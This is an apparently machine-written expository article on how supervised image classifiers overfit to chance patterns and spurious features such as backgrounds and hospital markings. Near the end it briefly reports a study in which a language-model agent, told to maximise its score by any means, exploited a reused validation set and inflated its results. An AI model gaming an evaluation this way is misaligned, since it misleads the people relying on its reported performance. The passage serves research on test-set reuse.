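# How supervised learning leads image classifiers to overfit to spurious patterns

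## Training data, the loss function and the assumption that test images resemble training images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers nearly always build classifiers by supervised learning. They collect pictures, have people label them, and run an algorithm that adjusts a general-purpose formula until its answers agree with the labels, without anyone specifying what a cow looks like. The result usually works well on pictures that resemble the collection. But if most of the cows in the collection stand on grass, a formula that responds to grass will also agree with most of the labels, and the procedure contains no instruction to use the animal instead. Researchers call the grass a spurious pattern. A classifier that depends on it can have an excellent test score and still fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

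### Labelled images, weights and a loss

Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 already had most of the necessary parts. As Hardt and Recht describe it in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the machine read a 20-by-20-pixel image through 400 photosensors and computed a weighted sum of the pixel values. It assigned the image to one class if the sum was positive and to the other if it was not. After each misclassification, it slightly adjusted the coefficients of the sum, which engineers call weights. A modern neural network has many layers and often millions of weights, but Hardt and Recht regard today's practice as surprisingly similar to the pattern classification of the 1960s.

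Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f_w$ for a network with weights $w$. For each image the network outputs a probability for every label on the list. A loss function then turns that output and the correct label into a single number, which is larger the worse the prediction. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

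$$\ell(f_w(x), y) = -\ln p_w(y \mid x)$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is 0.105 nats when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.693 when the probability is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1. A mistake made at 90% confidence therefore produces over twenty times the loss of a correct answer at the same confidence.

Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training images small:

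$$\hat R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i)$$

The search method is gradient descent. It starts from random weights, or from weights left over from earlier training on other images. At each step it works out how the average loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \hat R(w)$$

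Here $\eta$ is the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole collection at every step would be slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of images (stochastic gradient descent). The Perceptron's correction rule is an early case of this method.

In these formulas, the word "cow" is only a label to match. The input $x$ includes pixels of the animal and pixels of the grass without marking which are which, and gradient descent increases the influence of whatever lowers the loss.

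### From the training average to later images

Nobody needs a classifier for the training pictures, which have labels already. What matters is the loss on pictures that the classifier will meet later. Its average over all of them is the expected loss:

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f_w(x), y)]$$

$P$ is the probability distribution that pictures and labels come from. Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute $R(w)$. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* set out the standard workaround, which is to replace the expected loss with the average loss on the training data and choose the weights that minimise that average. Vapnik calls expected loss "risk", so the method is known as empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. One of his test cases was a five-layer network for reading digits from US mail. Trained on 9,709 examples to minimise the empirical risk, it misread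 5.1% of new digits, compared with roughly 2.5% for people. Supervised deep learning is still ERM, carried out over sets of neural networks, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

The average training loss can be minimised on any set of images, but taking a small average as evidence that the expected loss is small relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. This assumption says that training images and later images are independent draws from the same distribution $P$. Because each training image comes from $P$, its loss under a predictor fixed in advance equals $R(w)$ on average, so $\hat R(w)$ is an unbiased estimate of $R(w)$. The losses' deviations from $R(w)$ also tend to cancel as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers, because the draws are independent.

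If the later images come from a different distribution $Q$, the training average still converges to the expected loss under $P$ as the collection grows, and the loss under $Q$ may be very different. More images from $P$ make the estimate of the loss under $P$ more precise, but they don't remove the difference between the two losses.

Even without $Q$, the average loss on the training images underestimates the loss on new images, because gradient descent fits the weights to those same training images. Theorists have derived bounds on the gap between training and test error, and practitioners measure error on images they keep out of training.

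Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on which images it is applied to. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on learning theory, calls it reasonable and says that it amounts to working with a clean, well-curated dataset. Stray toads in a collection of cats and dogs would violate "identically", and repeated copies of a picture would violate "independently". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) objects that the assumption rarely holds in real-world settings. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because curation can make the images in a collection resemble each other but cannot control which pictures users send in afterwards.

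### Training, validation and test images

Researchers usually divide the labelled images at random into training, validation and test sets before training starts. They fit the weights to the training images and use the validation images for choices that gradient descent does not make, such as the step size or when to stop. They use the test images only at the end, to compute the score they publish. Since the weights do not depend on the test images, the average loss on them is a fair estimate of $R(w)$. With 1,000 independent test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about one percentage point.

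The random division also makes the test images follow more or less the same distribution as the training images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. The paper points out that people do this shuffling and that nature does not do it for them.

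In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) split their data to test classifiers both at locations seen in training and at new ones. Their 57,868 images came from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras in the wild triggered by motion or heat. All images from nine randomly chosen locations formed one test set, and those from one more location formed a validation set. At the other ten locations, images from odd days formed a second test set, and images from even days supplied 13,553 training images and another validation set. They never split a burst of consecutive frames between training and validation, because frames from the same burst are hardly independent. From each training run they kept two versions of the network, the one that did best on validation images from the training locations and the one that did best on those from the new location.

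On whole pictures that contained an animal, the error was 19.06% at locations seen in training and 41.04% at new ones. Randomly dividing all the pictures into training and test sets would have produced only an error close to the lower figure. The overall mix of species was similar at both sets of locations, so it probably does not account for the difference. Scenery probably does not fully explain it either. Training and testing on crops around the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was then about 2.4 times the error at familiar ones, up from about 2.2 times with whole pictures. Lighting and camera type also change with the location.

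### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network trained on them sorts landscapes by colour. Later papers sometimes describe this as an experiment by Beery and colleagues. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits them with training a network to tell camels from cows. They actually ran a smaller test, giving photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. It returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an animal on an Alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among the top five labels for either of two photographs of cows on a beach.

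Some numbers make the example easier to reason with. Take 1,000 training images, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 450 stand on grass and 50 on sand; of the camels, 450 stand on sand and 50 on grass. Consider a rule that looks only at the background and gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on grass and "camel" a probability of 0.9 on sand. It is right on 900 of the 1,000 images, and its average cross-entropy is

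$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.325 \text{ nats},$$

less than half of the 0.693 that coin-flipping would cost. New images from the same source have the same proportions, so there too the rule is right 90% of the time at the same loss. Then let the proportions reverse, so that 90% of the cows stand on sand and 90% of the camels on grass. Accuracy drops to 10%, and the loss rises to about 2.083 nats, three times that of coin-flipping.

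A rule based on the animal's shape labels all of these images correctly, provided it detects the shape correctly. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, its loss is about 0.010 nats whatever the background. In this simplified example, then, achieving a low loss does not alone favor the background rule, though photographs in which the shape is hard to make out can favor it.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

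Here, shape is the core feature, the property the label is meant to depend on. Background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training images but may not elsewhere. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a feature is spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none after deployment. This would exclude the background in the cows and camels example above, because the animal's shape already determines the label. A network can still rely on the background, so the wider definition is more useful for images.

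Both definitions refer to something outside the training data. Within the 1,000 images, grass predicts cows well, and no statistic computed from those images can identify the correlation as spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In ordinary statistics, the word instead describes a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used the causal sense. Many more papers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise (126) or was not relevant to the task (104). Others objected that it was harmful, or that a person would not use it.

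A causal definition would not settle which patterns are spurious. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so brightness predicts tidal range fairly well even though neither causes the other. They conclude that whether a pattern is spurious depends mostly on what the developer or user wants. This seems right for the cows, since grass is a legitimate clue if the user will only sort photographs from the same source, but a spurious one if the user wants to recognise cows anywhere. Once the user has said which images the classifier must handle, whether grass still predicts cows in them is a question of fact, so the choice is not arbitrary.

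To see where a classifier relies on a spurious feature, researchers sort the images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. The example has four. Cows on grass and camels on sand are majority groups, in which the background agrees with the label; cows on sand and camels on grass are minority groups, in which it does not. The average loss weights each group $g$ by its share $p_g$ of the images:

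$$\hat R(w) = \sum_g p_g \, \hat R_g(w)$$

The shares here are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so the two minority groups together have a tenth of the weight in the average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, regardless of that group's share. The background rule has an average accuracy of 90% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, while the shape rule has 100% on both.

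### Three ways to go wrong

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass, which separates overfitting from shortcuts, two failures that people often lump together. Their toy dataset consists of pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The rule "call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails even on these pictures, since both shapes are white. Other rules fit the training pictures but fail on new ones from the same source, which is overfitting in the textbook sense. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that work on both sets of pictures and fail only when the source changes. The intended rule, which is to classify by shape, still works when the source changes.

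A simple network with three fully connected layers learned a shortcut. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout as the training images, but did no better than chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut because it applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a network's design partly determines which shortcuts it can learn.

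In the cow and camel example, a classifier could fit a chance pattern if seven of the camel photographs happened to have a bird in the top left corner and none of the cow photographs did. A rule that used the bird would gain seven correct answers in training, but the pattern would not hold in the next thousand photographs from the same source. The link between cows and grass is not due to chance, so it would still hold in those photographs, and relying on it would lower overall accuracy only when the images came from somewhere else.

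A trained network can also use the background to classify the 900 majority images and memorise details peculiar to each of the remaining 100. The table gives the accuracies of idealised versions of these rules, assuming a random guess wherever a rule gives no answer.

| Rule | Training images | New images, same source | Worst group, same source | Backgrounds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
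| Chance details of each picture | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Background | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Background plus memorised exceptions | 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The mixture in the last row looks like mild, ordinary overfitting because its score is perfect on the training images and ten points lower on new ones. It would strictly count as overfitting in the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, but most of its answers come from a shortcut that the training score does not reveal.

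Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) reported similar results for a real network in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed waterbirds on land. A standard network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) classified every training image correctly. On new images from the same distribution, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird type and background was 60.0%.

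*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that the classifier first uses the spurious feature to fit the majority confidently. The loss on those images is then nearly flat, so they do little to make the classifier learn the core feature, and it overfits the remaining minority images. Early stopping gives some support for that order. When Sagawa and colleagues used the same settings but stopped training early, the network classified 86.2% of the training images correctly, but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. The fully trained network must have used some features of the birds as well as the background, because it scored 60.0% in the worst group, where a rule based only on the background would have scored zero.

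## Overfitting to chance patterns in a finite training set

A classifier can fail on new images even when the i.i.d. assumption holds exactly, because any finite set of pictures contains coincidences. The usual measure of this failure is the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss $R(w)$ and the average training loss $\hat R(w)$. Researchers often express the gap as a difference in accuracy instead. A network that correctly labels every training image but only 86% of new images from the same source has a gap of 14 percentage points.

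### A million features and 20 photographs

Take ten photographs of cows, ten of camels, and 1,000,000 yes/no features that have nothing to do with either animal. One feature might be whether a certain pixel is brighter than another. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each feature come out yes or no like the toss of a fair coin, independently for every photograph. A given feature then matches all 20 labels with probability $2^{-20}$, and the expected number of perfect features is

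$$10^6 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.95.$$

Suppose a training set has 20 photographs, each with one of two labels, and a learning algorithm can choose from a million independent random features, each with a 50% chance of matching any given label. The chance that at least one feature matches all 20 labels is about 61%. An algorithm that looks for the rule with the lowest training error will choose such a feature if it exists, but on new photographs the feature will be right only half the time. A feature picked before anyone looked at the photographs would probably have matched about ten labels. The perfect score comes from searching through a million candidates.

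With 40 photographs the expected number of perfect features falls to about one in a million. Near misses last longer. The best of the million features will typically still match about 35 of the 40 labels. (Real pixel features are less varied than coin tosses, since neighbouring pixels tend to agree, so a million of them offer fewer chances of a lucky match.)

### A bound for many candidate rules

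Statisticians can limit the damage in advance if they know how many rules the search could have chosen from. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, covers a single rule fixed beforehand. The probability that its error rate on $n$ training images differs from its expected error rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $M$ rules, the probability that at least one of them deviates that far is at most $M$ times as large. Setting this total to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ among the $M$ satisfies

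$$|\hat R(h) - R(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since the bound holds for all $M$ rules at once, it holds for whichever one the search selects. Here $R$ is the error rate, because the argument works only for a loss between 0 and 1, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The table applies the bound to the million features, with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Training images | Best chance feature, typical training accuracy | Its accuracy on new images | Bound on the gap |
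|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 66 points |
| 40 | 88% | 50% | 47 points |
| 1,000 | 58% | 50% | 9.4 points |
| 10,000 | 52% | 50% | 3.0 points |

With 20 images the bound is useless, since it allows a rule with a perfect training score to be wrong on 66% of new images. With 10,000 it is informative and not far above the actual gap of the luckiest feature. The number of rules matters little because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 images, increasing the number of features from a million to a trillion would raise the bound from 3.0 to 4.0 percentage points.

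For a neural network, however, even the logarithm is very large. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights. If each weight occupies 32 bits, $\ln M$ is about 36.6 million, and with 50,000 training images the bound on the gap is roughly 1,900 percentage points. Reducing the bound to three points would take about 20 billion images. The network's actual gap was between 11 and 14 points, depending on the training settings.

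### Networks that fit random labels

The count includes every possible setting of the weights, whether or not gradient descent can reach it. The best-known experiment of Zhang and colleagues gave strong evidence that gradient descent is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of these settings. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a random one. The small Inception network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images.

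A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. The researchers had not retuned anything for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Networks also fitted labels attached to images of pure pixel noise.

Any bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of images has the same value for the true and the random labels. To be correct for the random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test accuracy, so it is too loose to be useful for the true ones. The same objection applies to Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of how well a set of rules can match random labels. Zhang and colleagues expected it to be close to its maximum for these networks.

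They also proved that a network needs surprisingly few weights to memorise a whole collection of images. A two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ images with $d$ pixel values each. For CIFAR-10 at the image size they used, that is 102,352 weights. Their construction is in effect a lookup table. It projects the images onto a line, so that each has its own position, and gives the network one unit for each image. The unit stays at zero to the left of its image's position and rises to the right of it. Going from left to right, one can set each unit's weight so that the output is correct at the next image without changing the output at earlier ones.

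Theorists still disagree about how much this result changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that informative bounds must use something beyond the architecture, such as margins, the size of the weights, compression or a prior. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that suitable bounds had existed for decades. One of them replaces $\ln M$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P(h)$ is a prior weight given to each rule $h$ before anyone sees the data. If rules with shorter descriptions get more weight, a network that compresses to a small file has a tighter bound, however many other labellings its architecture could have fitted. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process, an older method without layers of learned features, can fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still do reasonably well on new images.

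This answers the claim that large networks ought to overfit, but the requirement is strict for small collections. With 50,000 images, a network must compress to about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes, to guarantee a gap of at most ten points. The bound also applies to a network after training, so it does not explain why gradient descent arrives at a compressible rule when the labels are real.

Networks don't memorise images as separately as the lookup table comparison suggests. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on randomly labelled subsets of CIFAR-10 and counted how often each image had to appear before the network fitted 95% of the labels. Their fitted curve gives just under 60 appearances per image for 3,125 images but only about 36 for all 50,000, even though no label helps to predict another. They also found the effect with random pixels, at least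 when they kept the batch size fixed, but they can't yet explain it.

### Double descent

Belkin and others observed in 2019 that as a model gains weights, its test error can fall, rise, and then fall again, which they called double descent. The error first falls because the model can represent more of the real pattern, then rises because the model starts to fit noise. Textbooks used to show only these two stages, as a U-shaped curve. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model first fits every training label, as *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes.

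Linear models give some idea of why. When a linear model has as many weights as there are training images, usually only one setting of the weights fits all the labels, including any wrong ones, and those weights may have to be very large. With more weights than images, infinitely many settings fit. Zhang and colleagues showed that stochastic gradient descent, started from zero, ends at the setting with the smallest weights overall. But small weights can't be the whole explanation. When the same researchers preprocessed handwritten digits before fitting such a model, the overall size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390, while its test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%.

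In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), simple networks trained on handwritten digits reproduced part of the curve. They kept improving on test images as they became wider, well past the width at which their training error became negligible, but the first rise in test error did not appear. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises research in which mislabelled training images made the peak much higher.

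Double descent probably matters little to someone training an image classifier today. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that researchers no longer expect it with suitable regularisation (any measure that discourages overfitting). The paper adds that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how vision transformers, a newer type of image network, improve with size. It is still a good reason not to judge overfitting by the number of weights.

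### Diverging losses and confident errors

Developers detect overfitting by plotting the average loss on training and validation images after each pass through the training set. Both curves fall at first. Then the training loss keeps falling towards zero while the validation loss levels off and often starts to rise.

Validation loss can rise even when accuracy does not change. The background rule for cows and camels has a loss of 0.325 nats at 90% confidence. At 99.9% confidence it would make the same mistakes, but its loss would more than double to 0.692 nats, almost the loss from giving each animal a 50% probability. Once a network labels all the training images correctly, training can still lower the loss on them by making the network more confident. The network then also becomes more confident on new images, including those it labels wrongly.

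Attri and Guth studied an extreme case by training 20 networks on the same random labels, varying only their random starting weights. The trained networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident during training but also disagreed more, and their accuracy stayed close to chance. Which wrong answer a network gave depended on its starting weights. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less. So if several copies of a classifier give different confident answers to the same picture, they have probably not learned a shared pattern that covers it. Completely random labels are artificial, however, and ordinary classifiers mix memorised details with patterns that carry over to new images.

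### Early stopping, weight decay and augmentation

Early stopping means keeping the weights from the point where the validation result was best. It helps if the network fits patterns common to many images before it fits the peculiarities of single ones. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that only weights which the training images keep pushing up stay large:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla_w \hat R(w)$$

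Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Augmentation randomly changes the training images each time they appear, for instance by cropping them or altering their brightness. This makes it harder for the classifier to recognise an individual image by the exact values of a few pixels.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without weight decay and augmentation. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training. The AlexNet used here is a reduced version of an older convolutional network.

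| Network and images | Neither | Weight decay | Augmentation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 86.03% | 89.31% | 89.05% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 77.36% | 79.66% | 81.22% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 67.18% | 72.95% | 77.84% |

The last ImageNet figure also includes dropout, which switches off random parts of a layer during training. Augmentation improved accuracy more than weight decay did in every row, and weight decay made almost no difference on the small Inception network. Early stopping could have raised ImageNet accuracy from 59.80% to 63.16% with no other measures, and from 67.18% to 72.57% with weight decay as the only other measure. Both gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the stopping point using the test images. They saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10.

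Regularisation does not always prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of random labels with weight decay and dropout on, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them on CIFAR-10. Regularisation seems to make some solutions easier to reach without ruling many out, which would also explain why the networks did fairly well without any of it.

Late overfitting harms a network's outputs more than the information in its inner layers. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes experiments in which Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on partly wrong labels. Test performance fell late in training, but a separate, simpler classifier using information from the inner layers could still do better on new images than the network itself. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*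 (2026) reports that memorisation hinders generalisation in some settings and helps it in others. The paper measures memorisation by how accurately extra outputs can predict a random label for each training image, and penalises memorisation during training.

### Using one test set again and again

A test set gives a fair estimate of a classifier's performance only if the classifier does not depend on that test set. If developers try many classifiers on the same test images and publish the best score, that score is too good for the same reason that the best of a million features looked good. Hardt and Recht warn that the test error can then be substantially too low.

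The counting bound shows that the harm is small for classifiers fixed in advance. With 1,000 such classifiers and 10,000 test images, no score should be off by more than about 2.3 percentage points. But developers look at earlier scores before they design the next classifier, so the bound no longer covers their final choice. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a two-class test with 10,000 images, reverses the answers in every set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote for each image. The vote will score about 60% on that test and about 50% on any other.

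*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had by then reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet images. To find out whether this reuse had led to overfitting, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They drew pictures from the original sources, the photo site Flickr for ImageNet and the Tiny Images collection for CIFAR-10, and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then tested classifiers from about a decade of research on the new sets.

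Every classifier did worse on the new test sets, losing 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The size of the new sets would explain an error of only about one point. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. However, the ranking hardly changed, and the better classifiers lost less. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If years of tuning had produced gains that existed only on the old test images, the later classifiers should have lost more than the earlier ones.

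Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to a difference in the images. They had shown each candidate picture to at least ten online workers and recorded what share chose it as an example of its class. In the main new set, which they matched to the old one on this measure, the average share was 73%, and classifiers scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In another version, drawn from the same pool of Flickr pictures but limited to those chosen most often, the average share was 93%, and classifiers scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The researchers acknowledged that test-set reuse might still have contributed a similar amount to every classifier's drop, which their comparison could not detect.

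*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reported that chance had affected the matching. A worker's vote is a noisy sign of how clear a picture is, and the Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures. Some of them got high votes by luck and entered the new set as if they were as clear as the originals. Fresh votes from 40 workers per picture averaged 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Any constant loss from reuse must be part of that remainder, along with the effects of every other difference between the two sets.

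Direct experiments also find small effects. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tried 30 random training settings per run on CIFAR-10 and chose the best one using either validation images or the test images. Choosing on the test images raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points and left the ranking of eight network designs unchanged. In almost half the runs, both methods picked the same settings. But the experiment covered only single searches that did not use earlier scores to choose new settings, so it cannot measure the overfitting that builds up when a whole field shares one test set.

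*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that the effect may be small partly because successful classifiers resemble each other. If they mostly make the same mistakes, testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with research agents built on a language model. One agent tuned a classifier or other model against a validation set. A second agent received only the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and largely reproduced the result. A summary that short can hold few details of particular validation images. The researchers then gave the first agent access to the validation data and told it to maximise its score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, its validation result was more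 than 10% better than its result on fresh data, and these advantages disappeared when the second agent worked from a short summary. Deliberately exploiting a reused validation set can therefore make scores seriously misleading, but ordinary tuning seems to leave most scores usable.

### More images from the same source

If grass and sand are added back to the 20 photographs in the same proportions as before, the background agrees with 18 of the labels. About 200 of the million chance features do at least as well, so the training score alone can't be used to tell the background apart from them. With 10,000 photographs from the same source, the best chance feature agrees with only about 52% of the labels, while the background still agrees with 90%.

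The counting bound also applies to the background rule, which satisfies it easily. The rule is equally accurate on training images and new ones, so its generalisation gap is zero. A larger collection therefore reduces the risk that a classifier learns chance patterns, but does not stop it from learning the connection between cows and grass, which is real in that source.

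## How spurious patterns get into training images

The link between cows and grass persists in a larger collection of images because it didn't arise by chance. Its cause also determines where it will stop holding. If cows appear on grass because they graze there, the link will hold in most new photographs of farms, but if photographers simply like such scenes, it may vanish in pictures from a fixed camera.

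Causal diagrams, in which arrows point from causes to effects, help distinguish the ways a spurious pattern can arise. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* uses one diagram for selection, one for a common cause of the label and the spurious feature, and one for a label that causes the feature. A single dataset can contain spurious patterns of all three kinds.

### Selection of images

Suppose cows stand on grass and on sand equally often, and a photographer takes pictures of 500 cows on each. She publishes 90% of the pictures with grass but 10% of those with sand, because cows on sand look odd to her. Her collection then has 450 cows on grass and 50 on sand. If she does the reverse with camels, she ends up with the 1,000 images of the cow and camel example. The background predicts the animal nine times out of ten in the pictures she published, even though the two were unrelated in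 the places she visited.

$$\text{animal} \rightarrow \text{picture enters the collection} \leftarrow \text{background}$$

Photographers choose what to photograph based on both the animal and the background, which is enough to make the two correlated in the images. Beery and colleagues note that people also prefer subjects that are well lit, in focus and centred.

Researchers sometimes introduce a spurious pattern themselves by taking each class from a different source. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 patients in Lombardy, criticises earlier work for this. Most published papers had taken their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a public database of children aged one to five, treated at a hospital in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could separate the classes by body size without learning anything about the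 disease. The hospital and equipment would also differ between the classes.

Two popular examples of selection are weaker evidence than they seem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they deliberately chose training pictures that would make it bad, to see whether people would notice. The other example is a military network that supposedly learned to tell sunny from cloudy weather instead of spotting tanks, but nobody has verified that story.

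### A common cause

Camera traps remove the influence of a photographer's taste, but their images still contain spurious patterns. In Beery and colleagues' data, each camera's background hardly changed, and each location had its own mix of species.

$$\text{background} \leftarrow \text{location} \rightarrow \text{species}$$

A network could learn that a certain rock usually appears with a coyote. That would help with later pictures from the same camera but not with pictures from other cameras. This is probably part of why errors more than doubled at new locations.

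If the location is the cause, more pictures from the same locations should do little to improve accuracy at new ones. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location, cropped around the animals. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, respectively. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, though the researchers expected many more than ten to narrow the gap in accuracy between training and new locations.

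They also estimated that a classifier needs about 500 training images of a species to identify it with a given error rate at familiar locations, and about 10,000 to do so at new ones. The factor of 20 is rough, because their fitted lines follow the data only loosely (the average $r^2$ is 0.26).

Models depended less on location when finding an animal than when identifying its species. When Beery and colleagues trained detectors to draw a box around the animal, the error rose by about 30% at new locations, compared with 115% for classifiers of whole pictures. This may be partly because information about which species usually visits a place doesn't help a detector find the animal.

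Researchers still use these pictures to study changes in location. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from the African savanna. The American pictures come mostly from semi-arid desert and woodland, so the two collections differ in both vegetation and species.

Hospitals can create the same structure when one has its own scanner, its own way of marking films, and sicker patients than the others.

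$$\text{marks of the scanner} \leftarrow \text{hospital} \rightarrow \text{share of patients with pneumonia}$$

A dataset might contain 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 300 patients at the first and ten at the second. A rule that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first a higher score. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random from the combined data, the rule ranks the patient with pneumonia higher 57% of the time, lower 1% of the time and equal 42% of the time. With ties settled by a coin toss, it is right 78% of the time without using any information about the lungs. Within either hospital it is right half the time, and it provides no basis for ranking patients at a third hospital.

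Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems, including 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. They trained convolutional networks on several combinations of the data for a simulated screening task, then tested them on X-rays from hospitals outside the training set.

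A pneumonia network has become a standard example of a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe it as relying on marks specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there, rather than on signs of disease in the lungs. This may overstate how networks behave in general, because a network can combine both kinds of evidence. But the first condition for the shortcut does seem to hold, since networks can tell X-rays from different hospitals and patient groups apart, according to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*.

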